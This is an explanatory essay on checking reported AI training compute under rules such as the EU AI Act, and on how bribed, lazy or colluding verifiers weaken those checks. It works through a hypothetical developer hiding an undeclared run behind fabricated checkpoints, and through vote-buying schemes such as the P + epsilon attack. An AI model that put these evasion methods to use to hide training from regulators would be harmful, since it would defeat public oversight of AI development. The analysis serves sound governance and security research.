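# Verifying reported compute use in AI training when verifiers may be paid to misreport

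## Compute reports and how they are checked

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a large AI model is one of the few facts about a training run that an outsider can hope to check. Some governments now require developers to tell a regulator when a model's training exceeds a set number of operations. Researchers have also sketched international agreements under which states would check one another's totals. In both settings, the developer supplies the figures and may have reasons to misreport them, so a separate verifier has to decide whether they are true. The verifier may be a government inspector, an auditing firm or a group of independent checkers who vote.

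A developer that wants to hide its compute use can try to deceive the verifier or bribe it to misreport. The main technical proposals for checking compute guard against deception and mostly assume the verifier is honest. How much protection they still provide when a verifier is bribed depends on how they work with an honest one.

### What a report contains and why rules count operations

A compute-use report is a developer's statement of which chips ran which workloads, for how long, and how many operations they performed. Operations are counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) names two groups that would want these reports verified. Developers may need to prove what went into a model, and chip owners, such as cloud companies, may need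 to show that no customer used their machines for a large unreported run.

Regulators use the number of operations in training as a proxy for what a model can do. The European Commission's stated reason, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, is that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adds that the largest runs are hard to hide because they need hundreds or thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks. But a harmless run and a forbidden one look alike from outside because both use the same hardware.

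The European Union's AI Act uses two compute thresholds, which the European Commission (2025) explained in guidelines in July 2025. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate language, images or video normally counts as a general-purpose model. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk. A developer may contest this presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not support it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer whose model exceeds the higher threshold has two weeks to notify the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, and must keep records of how it estimated its compute, as Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains. The timetable gave the AI Office full enforcement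 powers from August 2026.

The compute count includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pre-training, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A company that modifies someone else's model can itself become a provider. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the indicative test as whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the order is no longer in force.

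### A false report in numbers

The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to reach a total. An architecture-based estimate works from the model: for an ordinary language model, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of training text. A hardware-based estimate works from the machines, and it is the one that matters most for catching hidden work:

compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

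Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum. Shavit uses a figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Utilisation is the fraction of that maximum a real job achieves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from below 1% to around 90%, with about 50% common in well-run training.

Take a developer with 10,000 such chips, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

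10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

In the worked case, the developer declares that all of this went into one permitted job of 1,000 equal segments. A segment is the stretch of training between two saved states of the model, and each would occupy the whole cluster for a little over two hours. The developer runs only 600 of them. It invents saved states for the other 400 and uses the freed time, equal to 36 days of the full cluster, for an undeclared run. That run takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to cross the European systemic-risk threshold by itself. A committee of five verifiers checks the report. Each verifier replays the same ten randomly chosen segments from their saved starting states to see whether the reported end states result, and three votes decide whether the report stands.

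The report contains two lies. The developer claims work that never happened (the 400 missing segments) and hides work that did. Replay can expose only the false claim. A verifier that starts from the saved state before a fictitious segment and runs the declared training will get a different result from the one declared, but replaying declared segments cannot reveal a run that was never declared. Baker and colleagues build their whole framework around this distinction, requiring a verifier to establish that the declared uses of compute are accurate and, separately, that there are no undeclared uses on either known or unreported clusters.

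### Making every chip-hour add up

In compute accounting, the verifier works out the total capacity of all known chips, subtracts the declared workloads, and checks whether a large amount is left over. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a way to prove a negative. A developer cannot show directly that it never trained a forbidden model, but it can show that its chips' other work left too little capacity to train one.

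In the worked case, 10,000 chips over 90 days supply 21.6 million chip-hours. Had the developer declared only the 600 segments it ran, it would have explained about 13 million of them, and the remaining 8.6 million would invite a question. The 400 false segments exist to answer that question. Once every chip-hour needs an explanation, hidden work has to shelter behind inflated declared work, and inflated work is something a replay can expose. (The developer could instead say that the chips sat idle for 36 days. An electricity meter is a fairly direct test of that story.)

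Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the method has weaknesses. They list several "inflated compute use attacks", in which the declared results are genuine but the developer overstates the work behind them. A developer may claim to have run the same job, or nearly the same job, more often than it did. It may declare answers from a model that it could predict with less computation than the model needs. Or it may submit code padded with operations that do not affect the result, and skip those operations when it runs the job itself. A replay of padded code will reproduce the declared result exactly, so the verifier has to notice that much of the program does nothing useful. Baker and colleagues rate this attack the hardest of the three to counter. The fraud in the worked case is therefore fairly crude, since a better one would leave no false end states for the verifier to find.

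Utilisation causes trouble even without padding. One way to do the accounting, in Baker and colleagues' scheme, is to convert declared operations back into time:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose the developer in the worked case ran all 1,000 segments honestly but reached 50% utilisation while reporting 40%. The declared job would finish in 72 days, leaving 18 days for a secret run of about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and every segment would still pass replay. The verifier can close that gap by assuming that all developers reach 50%, but then an honest developer that reaches only 40% appears to be hiding a fifth of its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilisation that developers can achieve in practice, helping them reach it, and comparing the chips' power draw with what the declared jobs should consume. They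 conclude that monitoring chips from outside is suitable when a fairly small undeclared fraction does no great harm.

These checks also depend on the verifier knowing which chips exist. Even if the accounts for 10,000 chips balance perfectly, they don't cover another 4,000 in a building that nobody has declared.

### Shavit's procedure and what came after

Shavit's 2023 proposal combines most of these pieces into one system, and later work largely builds on it. The proposal assumes the developer is a "covert adversary", which will break the rule if and only if it can still appear compliant.

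1. An international body tracks advanced chips from the factory to their owners and keeps a directory of who holds which one. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips of the necessary kind, which is why Shavit thinks such a directory is feasible.
2. At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly freezes it and takes a snapshot of the part of the model then in its memory. The firmware keeps only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the underlying data change at all. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in innocent data just beforehand.
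3. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run: the settings, the training data in order, and the saved states along the way. The verifier receives hashes of the transcript at this stage, so the developer's secrets stay at home.
4. The verifier picks chips at random from the directory and inspects them. It confirms the serial number, reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
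5. For each logged hash the developer must produce a transcript that accounts for it. The parties load the transcript onto a "trusted cluster", a small set of isolated chips that both sides accept, and replay parts of it. If it holds up, the verifier checks whether the run it describes obeyed the rules.

The snapshots let the verifier detect hidden work without relying on the accounts. A hash from an undeclared run matches no honest declared transcript, so to hide the run the developer would have to forge a transcript that produces exactly those weights.

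To catch a run with probability p, a verifier needs about ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q) inspections, where q is the probability that an inspected chip holds an incriminating snapshot. Shavit calculates q from the share of chips that the run must have used and the rate of snapshots, which he assumes is one per chip every ten days. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, he calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. He estimates that covering ten million faster chips worldwide would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had in 2021.

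This part of the scheme would easily detect the hidden run in the worked case. If the run occupied every chip for 36 days, any one inspected chip would have about a 97% chance (1 − e^(−3.6)) of holding at least one snapshot of it. If the developer confined the run to 4,000 chips for the whole 90 days, five inspections would include at least one of those chips about 92% of the time. Both figures assume that the firmware records snapshots accurately and that the inspector reports what he finds.

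Shavit had no provably secure way to tell an authentic transcript from a forged one, which is the core of step 5. He borrowed replay methods from research on "proof of learning", in which a developer supports its claim to own a model by showing that it did the work of training it. Other researchers had already broken the original proof-of-learning scheme. Some forged training data that led, on replay, from one chosen saved state to the next. Others noticed that a verifier can practically replay only a tiny share of a run, so a developer that falsifies a modest number of saved states will usually escape detection.

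Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud answered both attacks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their protocol sets the starting weights and the order of the data from a random seed computed from the dataset, so the developer cannot choose either one or craft data to push the model towards a state picked in advance. They also found a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. A model fits data it has just seen slightly better than data it has not, and the effect fades as training goes on. A verifier can therefore check each saved state for this effect on the data that supposedly produced it. In experiments on GPT-2 and the Pythia models, all small by current standards, the effect appeared where expected, and the checks added as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run.

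That is an improvement, since invented saved states like the 400 in the worked case should lack the right traces. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol is still a set of heuristics. Reuel and colleagues point out that it covers only language models, that the tests tried attacks only one at a time, and that it does not apply when the training data are unknown in advance. This is the case in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and developers now rely heavily on that method.

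Work since then has mostly added independent sources of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, including power sensors, whistleblower programmes and devices that tap the traffic between chips, but they note that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. Petrie and colleagues propose placing a sealed processor beside each chip to issue signed receipts for the operations the chip performs, which other processors could then add up. Cryptographic proofs of a whole training run would remove the need for replay, but they are still far too slow at this scale.

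### Commitments and random samples

Replaying a sample of segments works only if the developer cannot tailor its report to the sample. If the developer in the worked case knew beforehand which ten segments the committee would choose, it could make those ten genuine and fake any of the others. It could also cheat if it learned the choice afterwards and could still revise its saved states.

Before anyone draws the sample, the developer commits to its records by publishing hashes of its saved states, data and settings, so that it cannot revise them later without detection. The hashes disclose nothing useful about the model. When the developer later hands over the state at the start of a segment, the verifier hashes it and compares the result with the published hash, which reveals any alteration. Shavit also suggests having the chip's firmware log a hash of the data and settings at the start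 of training, when the developer cannot yet know what the model will look like when a snapshot is taken. Once the commitment is in place, the verifier draws segments at random, replays each one, and accepts it if the result is close enough to the declared state. An exact match is not required because chips round numbers differently.

In the worked case, 600 of the 1,000 segments are genuine. A single random replay misses the fraud with probability 0.6, and ten all miss it with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the ten segments must all be different, the probability is slightly lower. An honest committee therefore rejects this report more than 99% of the time.

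That result is strong because the fraud is large. A developer that invented only 50 segments out of 1,000 would pass ten replays about 60% of the time, and the committee would need about 90 replays to cut that chance to 1%. The developer would gain less, around 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden compute per run, but it could repeat the fraud in later runs. Tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment matter most against this kind of small, repeated fraud.

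Replay is also expensive. Ten segments are 1% of the declared run, so a verifier with 100 chips of the same type and the same utilisation would need 90 days to replay them, and five verifiers together would use 5% as much compute as the run. Having five verifiers helps if one of them is wrong or lying, but it doesn't reduce the chance that the draw misses the fraud, because all five replay the same ten segments.

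### Where a payment could go

The 0.6% figure depends on everyone who handles the evidence reporting it truthfully. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer can trust the verifier with its data and weights, and their protocol does not separately check the verifier's verdict. When Baker and colleagues mention bribery at trusted clusters, they are concerned with theft of the developer's secrets. Their observation that a cheat will attack whichever check is least likely to catch it also applies to bribed verifiers. A developer with money to spend on bribes can choose among at least four people.

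The inspector who counts chips may be the best value for a bribe. If the inspector certifies 6,000 chips when there are 10,000, the developer can truthfully declare a job of 600 segments. The declared work exactly fills the certified capacity and every replay succeeds, leaving the other 4,000 chips available for the hidden run.

A verifier who replays training segments can report a match after finding a mismatch, or without doing the replay at all. In the worked example, the developer needs three of five verifiers to do this. A verifier who learns early which segments will be checked can also sell that information to the developer before it commits to its saved states.

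An attestation is a signed statement that some fact about compute use is true, and whoever holds the signing key controls which attestations others will believe. The holder may use the key to approve the firmware that logs snapshots or to certify the records a chip produces. Shavit briefly notes that a chipmaker could collude with a developer to put a back door in the firmware, which would switch off logging on every chip that runs it.

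The person who settles disputes can overrule all the verifiers. Suppose four verifiers report that segment 417 fails, and the developer objects that the verifiers' hardware was at fault. The developer then needs to bribe only the person who rules on that objection.

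## Lazy, faulty, bribed and colluding verifiers

A verifier might approve a false report because it was bribed, its hardware is faulty, it skipped the replay to save money, or it secretly belongs to the developer. These failures need different remedies. For example, a large deposit may stop a verifier from taking a bribe, but it won't fix a misconfigured machine.

### How a verifier can fail

Suppose segment 417 in the worked case is one of the 400 that the developer invented, and one of the ten the committee must replay. An honest verifier replays it, gets a different end state from the declared one and reports a mismatch, whatever the replay costs and whatever anyone offers it. A faulty verifier tries to do the same but gets the wrong answer, perhaps because someone set its tolerance for rounding errors too loosely. Faults are unintentional, so they can just as easily make a verifier reject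 a genuine segment from an honest developer.

A lazy verifier reports a match without replaying anything. This saves it about $432,000, the cost of ten replays at 21,600 chip-hours each and an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2024) distinguishes laziness from malicious behaviour, in which a verifier does the work and then misreports what it found.

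A verifier can have good reason to skip checks even when nobody has offered it a bribe. If penalties deter developers from cheating, replays find nothing, and a verifier that earns its fee either way earns most by approving every report without checking. Once verifiers do that, cheating becomes worthwhile again, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. Zhao and colleagues prove that if verifiers report only "pass" or "fail", and checking costs anything, no payment rule gives a stable outcome in which the developer and the verifiers are all certain to be honest. A bonus for catching cheats helps only when cheating is fairly common. Suppose that catching a cheat pays $1 million more than approving a report, and that one segment costs $43,200 to replay. By their formula, a verifier then earns most by skipping the replay whenever fewer than about 4% of reports are false. In the worked case,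 three lazy verifiers would approve the false report without the developer paying any bribes.

A rational verifier does whatever pays it most, so depending on the payments, it may behave exactly like an honest verifier or exactly like a lazy one. A Byzantine verifier may behave in any way, even against its own interest. For example, it might fail genuine segments out of a grudge and forfeit its deposit. Rewards and fines can steer a rational verifier, but a committee can protect itself from Byzantine members only by outnumbering them. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) study a client that pays two cloud providers to run the same computation and compares their answers. They consider the rational model more realistic for companies, since a cloud provider is more likely to cut corners for profit than to attack a client for no reason. They accept that this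 model gives a weaker guarantee.

A covert verifier cheats only if it is unlikely to be caught. Shavit made this assumption about developers, and it can apply to verifiers too. A covert verifier acts differently from a rational one when both the risk of exposure and the bribe are large. If the chance of exposure is 50% and the bribe is worth ten times what the verifier stands to lose, a rational verifier accepts the bribe but a covert one refuses it.

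A bribed verifier receives a payment or other benefit on condition that it misreports. It does not need to replay segment 417, because it has already agreed what to report. A coerced verifier misreports to avoid a harm, such as the loss of its operating licence or the arrest of a relative. A threatened loss of $10 million and an offered payment of $10 million may look much the same to the verifier, but the developer may pay little or nothing if a threat succeeds. A developer that cannot afford to bribe a committee may therefore still be able to intimidate it.

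Every bribe involves collusion between a verifier and the developer, but verifiers can also collude with each other without being paid. Three of them might agree that one will replay the segments while the other two copy its answers and claim to have done the work. Dong and colleagues define collusion as coordinated action that follows from a mutual agreement, and stress that the colluders remain separate parties with their own interests. Each colluder may therefore gain by betraying the others.

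The risk of betrayal does not deter collusion when one party poses as several verifiers, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. If three of five verifiers are separately registered companies with the same secret owner, that owner controls the vote and has no partner who might betray it.

### The price of three votes

Suppose that a verifier would lose an amount L if someone exposed its false vote. L includes its deposit and the future income that it would forfeit. If the probability of exposure is p, the false vote costs the verifier pL on average, so a rational verifier accepts any bribe b for which:

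b > pL

Three votes therefore cost the developer about 3pL. If the false report is worth V to the developer, the committee is safe from purchase only if:

3pL > V

At $2 each, the hidden run's 8.64 million chip-hours are worth about $17.3 million. If p, the chance of exposure, is 0.1, L must exceed about $58 million for each verifier, or $288 million across the committee. The required stake per verifier falls to about $11.5 million if p is 0.5 and rises to $576 million if p is 0.01.

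Future fees are unlikely to supply $58 million. A verifier that made a 10% margin on its ten replays would earn $43,200 per audit, so it would need more than 1,300 such audits to earn that much. Most of L has to come from a deposit or from other business the verifier would lose.

The formula assumes that verifiers are risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 10% chance of losing $58 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $5.8 million. It also assumes that they have no moral objection to lying. The $17.3 million figure is a lower bound on V, because a developer that only wanted more chip time could rent it openly at that price. A developer hides a run because the model is forbidden, or because declaring the run would bring obligations that cost more than the chips. If the hidden run were worth $100 million, L would have to exceed $333 million.

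A bribed verifier can skip the replay and save the $432,000 it would cost, so it will accept a bribe slightly smaller than pL. This raises the required L from $58 million to about $62 million.

The probability of exposure also depends on how the committee votes. If the developer bribes only three of the five verifiers, the other two report mismatches, and the split vote makes scrutiny more likely. Suppose a 3–2 vote raises p to 0.3, while a unanimous vote leaves it at 0.1. Bribing three verifiers would then cost 0.9L (3 × 0.3L), while bribing all five would cost only 0.5L (5 × 0.1L), so the developer would do better to bribe all five.

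A deposit deters misreporting only if someone rechecks the evidence after the committee's verdict. Otherwise p, the probability of exposure, is close to zero, and even a very large deposit deters no one.

### Mixed committees and the timing of an approach

Real committees probably contain a mixture of types. Distributed-systems researchers sometimes use the BAR model, which has Byzantine, altruistic and rational members. Altruistic members follow the rules even when they would gain by breaking them. The aim is to design a protocol that works as long as the number of Byzantine members stays below a limit, even if all the others are rational.

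The cost of buying a false verdict depends on the mix of verifiers. In a five-member committee with one Byzantine member, two altruistic members and two rational ones, the Byzantine member in the worst case supports the false report for nothing, so the developer has to buy only two votes. In the worked case, L would then have to exceed about $86 million. But if three of the five are altruistic, the developer cannot buy a majority at any price. An honest majority therefore protects against bribery only if its members would refuse any offer.

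The price also depends on when the developer learns who the verifiers are. Cryptographers call an attacker static if it must choose its targets in advance, and adaptive if it can choose them as events unfold. Suppose an agency draws five verifiers at random from a pool of 100, and a static attacker has already corrupted 20 of them. The chance that corrupt verifiers take a majority of the seats is about 5%, using the standard formula given in *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The attacker would need to corrupt 50 of the 100 for an even chance. An adaptive attacker can wait until the agency names the five verifiers, so it needs to corrupt only three people.

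Random sampling of segments does not prevent this, because the developer can still find out who will vote even if it doesn't know which ten segments the committee will replay.

### What published schemes assume

Wang and colleagues' scheme checks the answers a language model produces on other people's machines, rather than its training. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a committee replays random parts of training that a customer has outsourced. Together with Zhao's and Dong's schemes, these cover a fair range of assumptions about verifiers.

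| Scheme | What the checkers do | Assumptions about them | What a bribe changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | A committee replays parts of a training run | Most members are honest; all participants are economically rational | Rational members stop being honest if the offer is high enough |
| Zhao and colleagues | Several verifiers replay the same parts of a training run | No more than two of five collude | The developer can buy a third |
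| Wang and colleagues | A random committee recomputes a model's answer | Most of the whole pool is honest; each verifier has an independent chance of being adversarial | The developer targets whoever is on the committee |
| Dong and colleagues | Two cloud providers run the same task | Both are rational and risk-neutral; no money comes from outside | Outside money arrives |

Su and colleagues put attacks that corrupt a majority of the committee outside the scope of their paper. They also assume that participants maximise their expected payoff "under the settlement rule". These assumptions are compatible if honesty pays best under the rule and nobody offers other payments. But if a developer offers more than pL to three members who maximise their income, the committee loses its honest majority. Both assumptions can then hold only if "payoff" excludes bribes, in which case the scheme does not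 cover a developer that pays them.

Su and colleagues' settlement formulas also make a vote fairly cheap to buy. The formulas include a fee to cover the committee's costs but no deposit or fine for its members, so L is little more than a member's future fees. A real deployment could add deposits, since Su and colleagues treat building the committee as a separate problem that existing protocols can solve.

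The deposit in their scheme comes from the party that does the training. They derive a condition under which that party prefers to be honest:

(d − e)(R + F) > S + (1 − d)G

Here d is the probability that the audit detects cheating, and e is the probability that it wrongly rejects honest work. R is the payment for the job, F the fine for failing the audit, S the cost that cheating saves, and G any further gain from cheating successfully. In the worked case, nobody pays the developer for its report, so R is zero. With an honest committee, d is about 0.994, and Su and colleagues suggest 0.005 for e. If the $17.3 million of freed chip time is the only gain, a fine of about $17.5 million is enough to deter cheating.

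If the developer buys three votes, the probability of detection falls to zero, the left side of the condition turns negative, and no fine can satisfy it. Raising the developer's deposit doesn't help, because the bribed committee decides whether to take it.

A bribed majority could undermine the audit before it starts, because Su and colleagues rely on the same committee to check that whoever set the tolerance for rounding differences did so honestly. If the committee approved a loose tolerance, false segments might pass even when honest verifiers replay them.

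Zhao and colleagues examine collusion directly, and their example matches the worked case, with five verifiers and three votes needed. In their scheme a developer can disguise an invented segment as a planted check, and five honest verifiers detect the disguise half the time. The probability of detection falls to 5/16 if one verifier colludes with the developer, and to 1/8 if two do. They calculate that making up for this takes 60% more replays with one colluder and 300% more with two, so a committee that would otherwise replay ten segments would need to replay 16 or 40.

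Three colluding verifiers control the vote, so no number of replays helps against them. The scheme assumes that at most two verifiers collude, but nothing in it makes the third more expensive to bribe than the second. The third may even be cheaper, because the scheme judges verifiers by comparing their answers, so three who give the same false answer will look correct and are less likely to be penalized.

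In their game-theoretic analysis, Wang and colleagues assume that each verifier has an independent chance of being adversarial and that adversarial verifiers can collude. Independence is a reasonable assumption for hardware faults, or for verifiers that were already corrupt when the scheduler selected them. It fails against an adaptive attacker, because a verifier becomes worth bribing once it is on the committee.

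Their remedy for a captured committee is a second, larger one. By their formula, if 80% of verifiers are honest and numerical errors are negligible, a second committee of about 26 gives the right answer at least 99% of the time. A developer would then have to buy 14 votes instead of three, but only if someone calls for the second round. They work out the incentives for an operator to appeal when the first committee rejects its answer, but a developer that has paid for an acceptance won't appeal against it. As they describe it, the algorithm does let any verifier demand another round, so much depends on whether an outvoted verifier can afford to.

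Elsewhere, the paper requires only one honest verifier per task, provided that verifier can prove the error to everyone else. Bribery is harder under this assumption than under the others in the table. The developer would have to bribe all five verifiers, because a single refusal would defeat the plan. That would cost 5pL, so with p still at 0.1, L need only exceed about $35 million in the worked case to make the bribes unprofitable.

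Dong and colleagues assume that funds flow only among the parties in their model, which explicitly excludes bribes from a client's rival and fines from a court. They let one cloud provider bribe the other, but cap the bribe at the cost of the computation, because the two providers gain only what they save by skipping the computation. In the worked case, the equivalent cap would be $432,000 per verifier, but the developer could offer each of three verifiers up to $5.8 million, about 13 times as much, and still break even.

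They suggest that a client facing outside bribes could raise the deposit until it exceeds the benefit from cheating. The logic is sound, but whoever sets the deposit has to know how large that benefit is. A regulator can estimate the price of chip time, but it may have little idea what a hidden model is worth to its developer.

*Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally against relying on rationality alone, concluding that rationality assumptions give "a false sense of security". It models the computers that vote on a blockchain's records. Without outside payments, honest behaviour is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any participant who deviates alone ends up worse off. The paper then adds an outsider who offers participants a share of the profits from a fraud and calls for action only when enough have joined.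 In this model, joining never pays less than staying honest and sometimes pays more.

Their proof assumes that joining the plot is free of risk, so a participant who signs up loses nothing if too few others do. That may not be true for a verifier of compute reports, since agreeing to take a bribe could itself be a crime and the offer could be a trap. The result therefore doesn't establish that every rational verifier would accept a bribe, but it does show that a proof that honesty is the best strategy within a scheme tells us little about what verifiers will do when someone outside it is willing to pay them.

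### Reputation, law and conscience

Bribing real verifiers may cost far more than pL. An auditing firm that sells one verdict risks losing all its other clients, so its L may be the value of the whole business. A bribe cannot give back years in prison, and people who dislike risk will want much more than their average loss to accept even a small chance of prison. Dong and colleagues note that a scheme can adjust its deposits for attitudes to risk. Some people will refuse any bribe, which puts them in the altruistic group.

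Honest verifiers also make it risky to offer a bribe. If one verifier in three would report an offer to the authorities, a developer that approaches three at random has only about a 30% chance of not being reported. The bribe-price formula omits this risk, which could easily matter more than the deposit.

These are good reasons to think many verifiers would be hard to bribe, but they don't apply equally to everyone involved in a verdict. The developer may not need to bribe the firm if it can bribe the engineer who runs the replay and enters the result. The engineer didn't put up the $58 million deposit. If exposure would cost her $3 million in lost earnings and legal penalties, and the probability of exposure is 0.1, the formula gives a minimum bribe of $300,000. The firm's deposit protects the verdict only if it leads the firm to supervise its staff closely, for example by having two people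 replay each segment.

The law may not help if the verifier's state backs the developer. A verifier might also approve a false report without a bribe, as a matter of conscience, because she believes that her country must not fall behind in AI.

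## Conditional bribes and how they are enforced

The bribe price of pL depends on both sides keeping the bargain, but either can break it. If the developer in the worked case pays a verifier before the vote, the verifier can keep the money and still report that segment 417 fails. If the developer promises to pay afterwards, it can refuse once it has the verdict it wanted. No court will enforce the deal, and neither side can complain about a breach without admitting to the bribery.

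Reputation partly solves this problem. Dal Bó (2000), in *Bribing Voters*, models an outsider who tries to buy a committee's decision. He assumes that voters believe the outsider's promises because it will deal with many committees and wants a reputation for paying. A large AI developer that files a report for every model is in a similar position. The two sides could also give the money to an intermediary they both trust, though that adds another person who might reveal the bribe.

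### Contracts that hold the money

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. It can hold money and release it automatically once someone proves that a stated condition has been met. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres et al., 2025) uses such a contract as the trusted intermediary. The briber deposits the money and specifies the message it wants signed. Anyone entitled to the bribe must submit the signature to collect it, and the briber can't then withhold payment.

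Compute audits are vulnerable to conditional bribes because verifiers sign their votes. If verifiers can show their signed votes to outsiders, a contract can check a vote before paying the bribe. Rules that make it impossible for verifiers to prove how they voted would prevent this check.

A briber with an enforceable contract can also choose what to pay for. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes "guided" bribes, which reward a participant for following instructions, from "effective" bribes, which pay only if the attack succeeds. With an effective bribe, the participants bear the risk of failure. A briber can also pay only if the attack fails, which is much cheaper.

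### A bribe that costs nothing

Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes an attack that he credits to Andrew Miller. It targets any scheme that asks people to vote on a fact and pays those who vote with the majority. Such schemes rely on each voter expecting the others to tell the truth, so that voters get paid for telling the truth too.

Suppose an agency pays each of the five verifiers in the worked case P = $475,000 (the cost of ten replays plus a 10% margin) if it votes with the majority, and nothing otherwise. The developer promises $500,000, or P plus a small amount ε, to any verifier that votes to accept the false report, but only if that verifier ends up in the minority.

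| False votes among the other four | Honest vote pays | False vote pays, no bribe offered | False vote pays, bribe offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $475,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| 1 | $475,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $475,000 | $475,000 | $475,000 |
| 3 | $0 | $475,000 | $475,000 |
| 4 | $0 | $475,000 | $475,000 |

The table leaves out replay costs because a verifier who is offered a bribe has reason to think the report is false, and could vote either way without checking.

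Without the bribe, a verifier wants to vote the way it expects the others to. With the bribe, a false vote pays more in four rows and the same in the fifth, whatever the verifier expects. If all five verifiers reason this way, they accept the report unanimously. The agency pays each of them $475,000, and the developer pays nothing because nobody is in the minority.

Buterin's table covers only the cases where the other voters' majority settles the result. It omits the case where one verifier's vote is decisive and that verifier earns the same either way. This case matters in a committee of five, because a verifier with even a slight preference for honesty would vote honestly if it expected to be decisive. The developer can make the false vote pay more in this case by also promising, say, $1,000 to each member of a 3–2 majority for the false report. It would still pay nothing if all five voted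 for the false report.

### Premises and replies

To make its promise believable, the developer can put the money in escrow. It needs only $1 million, because at most two verifiers can misreport and be outvoted, and it recovers the money if the attack works. Buterin relays a reply from Paul Sztorc, who proposed that voters put down large deposits and that the minority lose more of its deposits the closer the vote. If a 3–2 vote cost each losing verifier a $58 million deposit, the developer would need about $117 million in escrow, which it would still recover if the attack worked. Buterin suggests that people might be comfortable assuming that no attacker is that large, but a company that runs 10,000 advanced chips may well be able to raise $117 million for a few weeks.

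Dal Bó examines a different limit, in which voters ignore offers that total more than the decision is worth to the briber. He finds that this can protect a committee of three, but only if the briber's gain is too small to compensate any two members. Escrow weakens this protection because voters can see the money.

The attack also works only if the majority vote alone determines who gets paid. Ethereum Foundation's *Subjectivity Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015) explains why this is hard to avoid for many facts. If voters report an absurd temperature for San Francisco, no cryptographic test can show whether the report is true or the voters were bribed. Training segments are easier to check because anyone with the saved state, the data and suitable chips can rerun segment 417. An agency could therefore pay or fine verifiers according to a later replay by someone else. If a false vote then carries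 an expected penalty of $5.8 million, a verifier in a unanimous false committee expects to lose about $5.3 million, while an honest one only goes unpaid, so the developer would have to actually pay verifiers enough to cover that loss.

Appeals to another round of voting are less reliable. Buterin considers letting each round decide who earned the rewards in the round before, which would force an attacker to corrupt every future round. But he points out that the attacker could pay everyone in some distant round outright. Voters who expected that round to be corrupt would then want to cooperate with the attacker in the round before it, and so on back to the present. A more hopeful reply in *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, suggests that if voters on the winning side split a fixed total and anyone can appeal, some may gain by forcing appeals in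 the hope that the attacker runs out of money and has to pay the promised bribes.

Verifiers could also coordinate to collect the bribe without delivering the verdict the briber wants. In the worked case, three could vote honestly and two falsely, which defeats the report and earns the two liars $500,000 each. In *The P epsilon Attack Precommitment in Cryptoeconomics*, an online discussion of the attack, Buterin agrees that voters who could all commit to the same strategy would vote falsely with a probability just under one half, but he objects that each would then have a reason to vote falsely more often. A committee of five can do slightly better by naming the two liars in advance. None of the five then gains by switching alone, because each honest vote is decisive and falls in the tied row. However, the extra $1,000 for a bare false majority would give each honest voter a reason to switch.

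Someone else may outbid the developer. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that in many disputes the attacker has an opponent with as much to lose as the attacker has to gain. If both sides offer bribes of this kind, the winner pays nothing and the loser may have to pay almost half the voters, so a failed attack can be ruinous. Compute audits rarely have such an opponent, because a false report harms the public and no single victim has $17.3 million at stake.

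### Paying only for decisive votes

An agency can stop the P + epsilon attack by paying verifiers the same fee however they vote. The attack Dal Bó describes works even then. The voters in his model receive no reward for agreeing with each other, and all of them would be worse off if the briber won. Verifiers might be in that position if accepting fraudulent reports eventually discredited the audits that provide their income.

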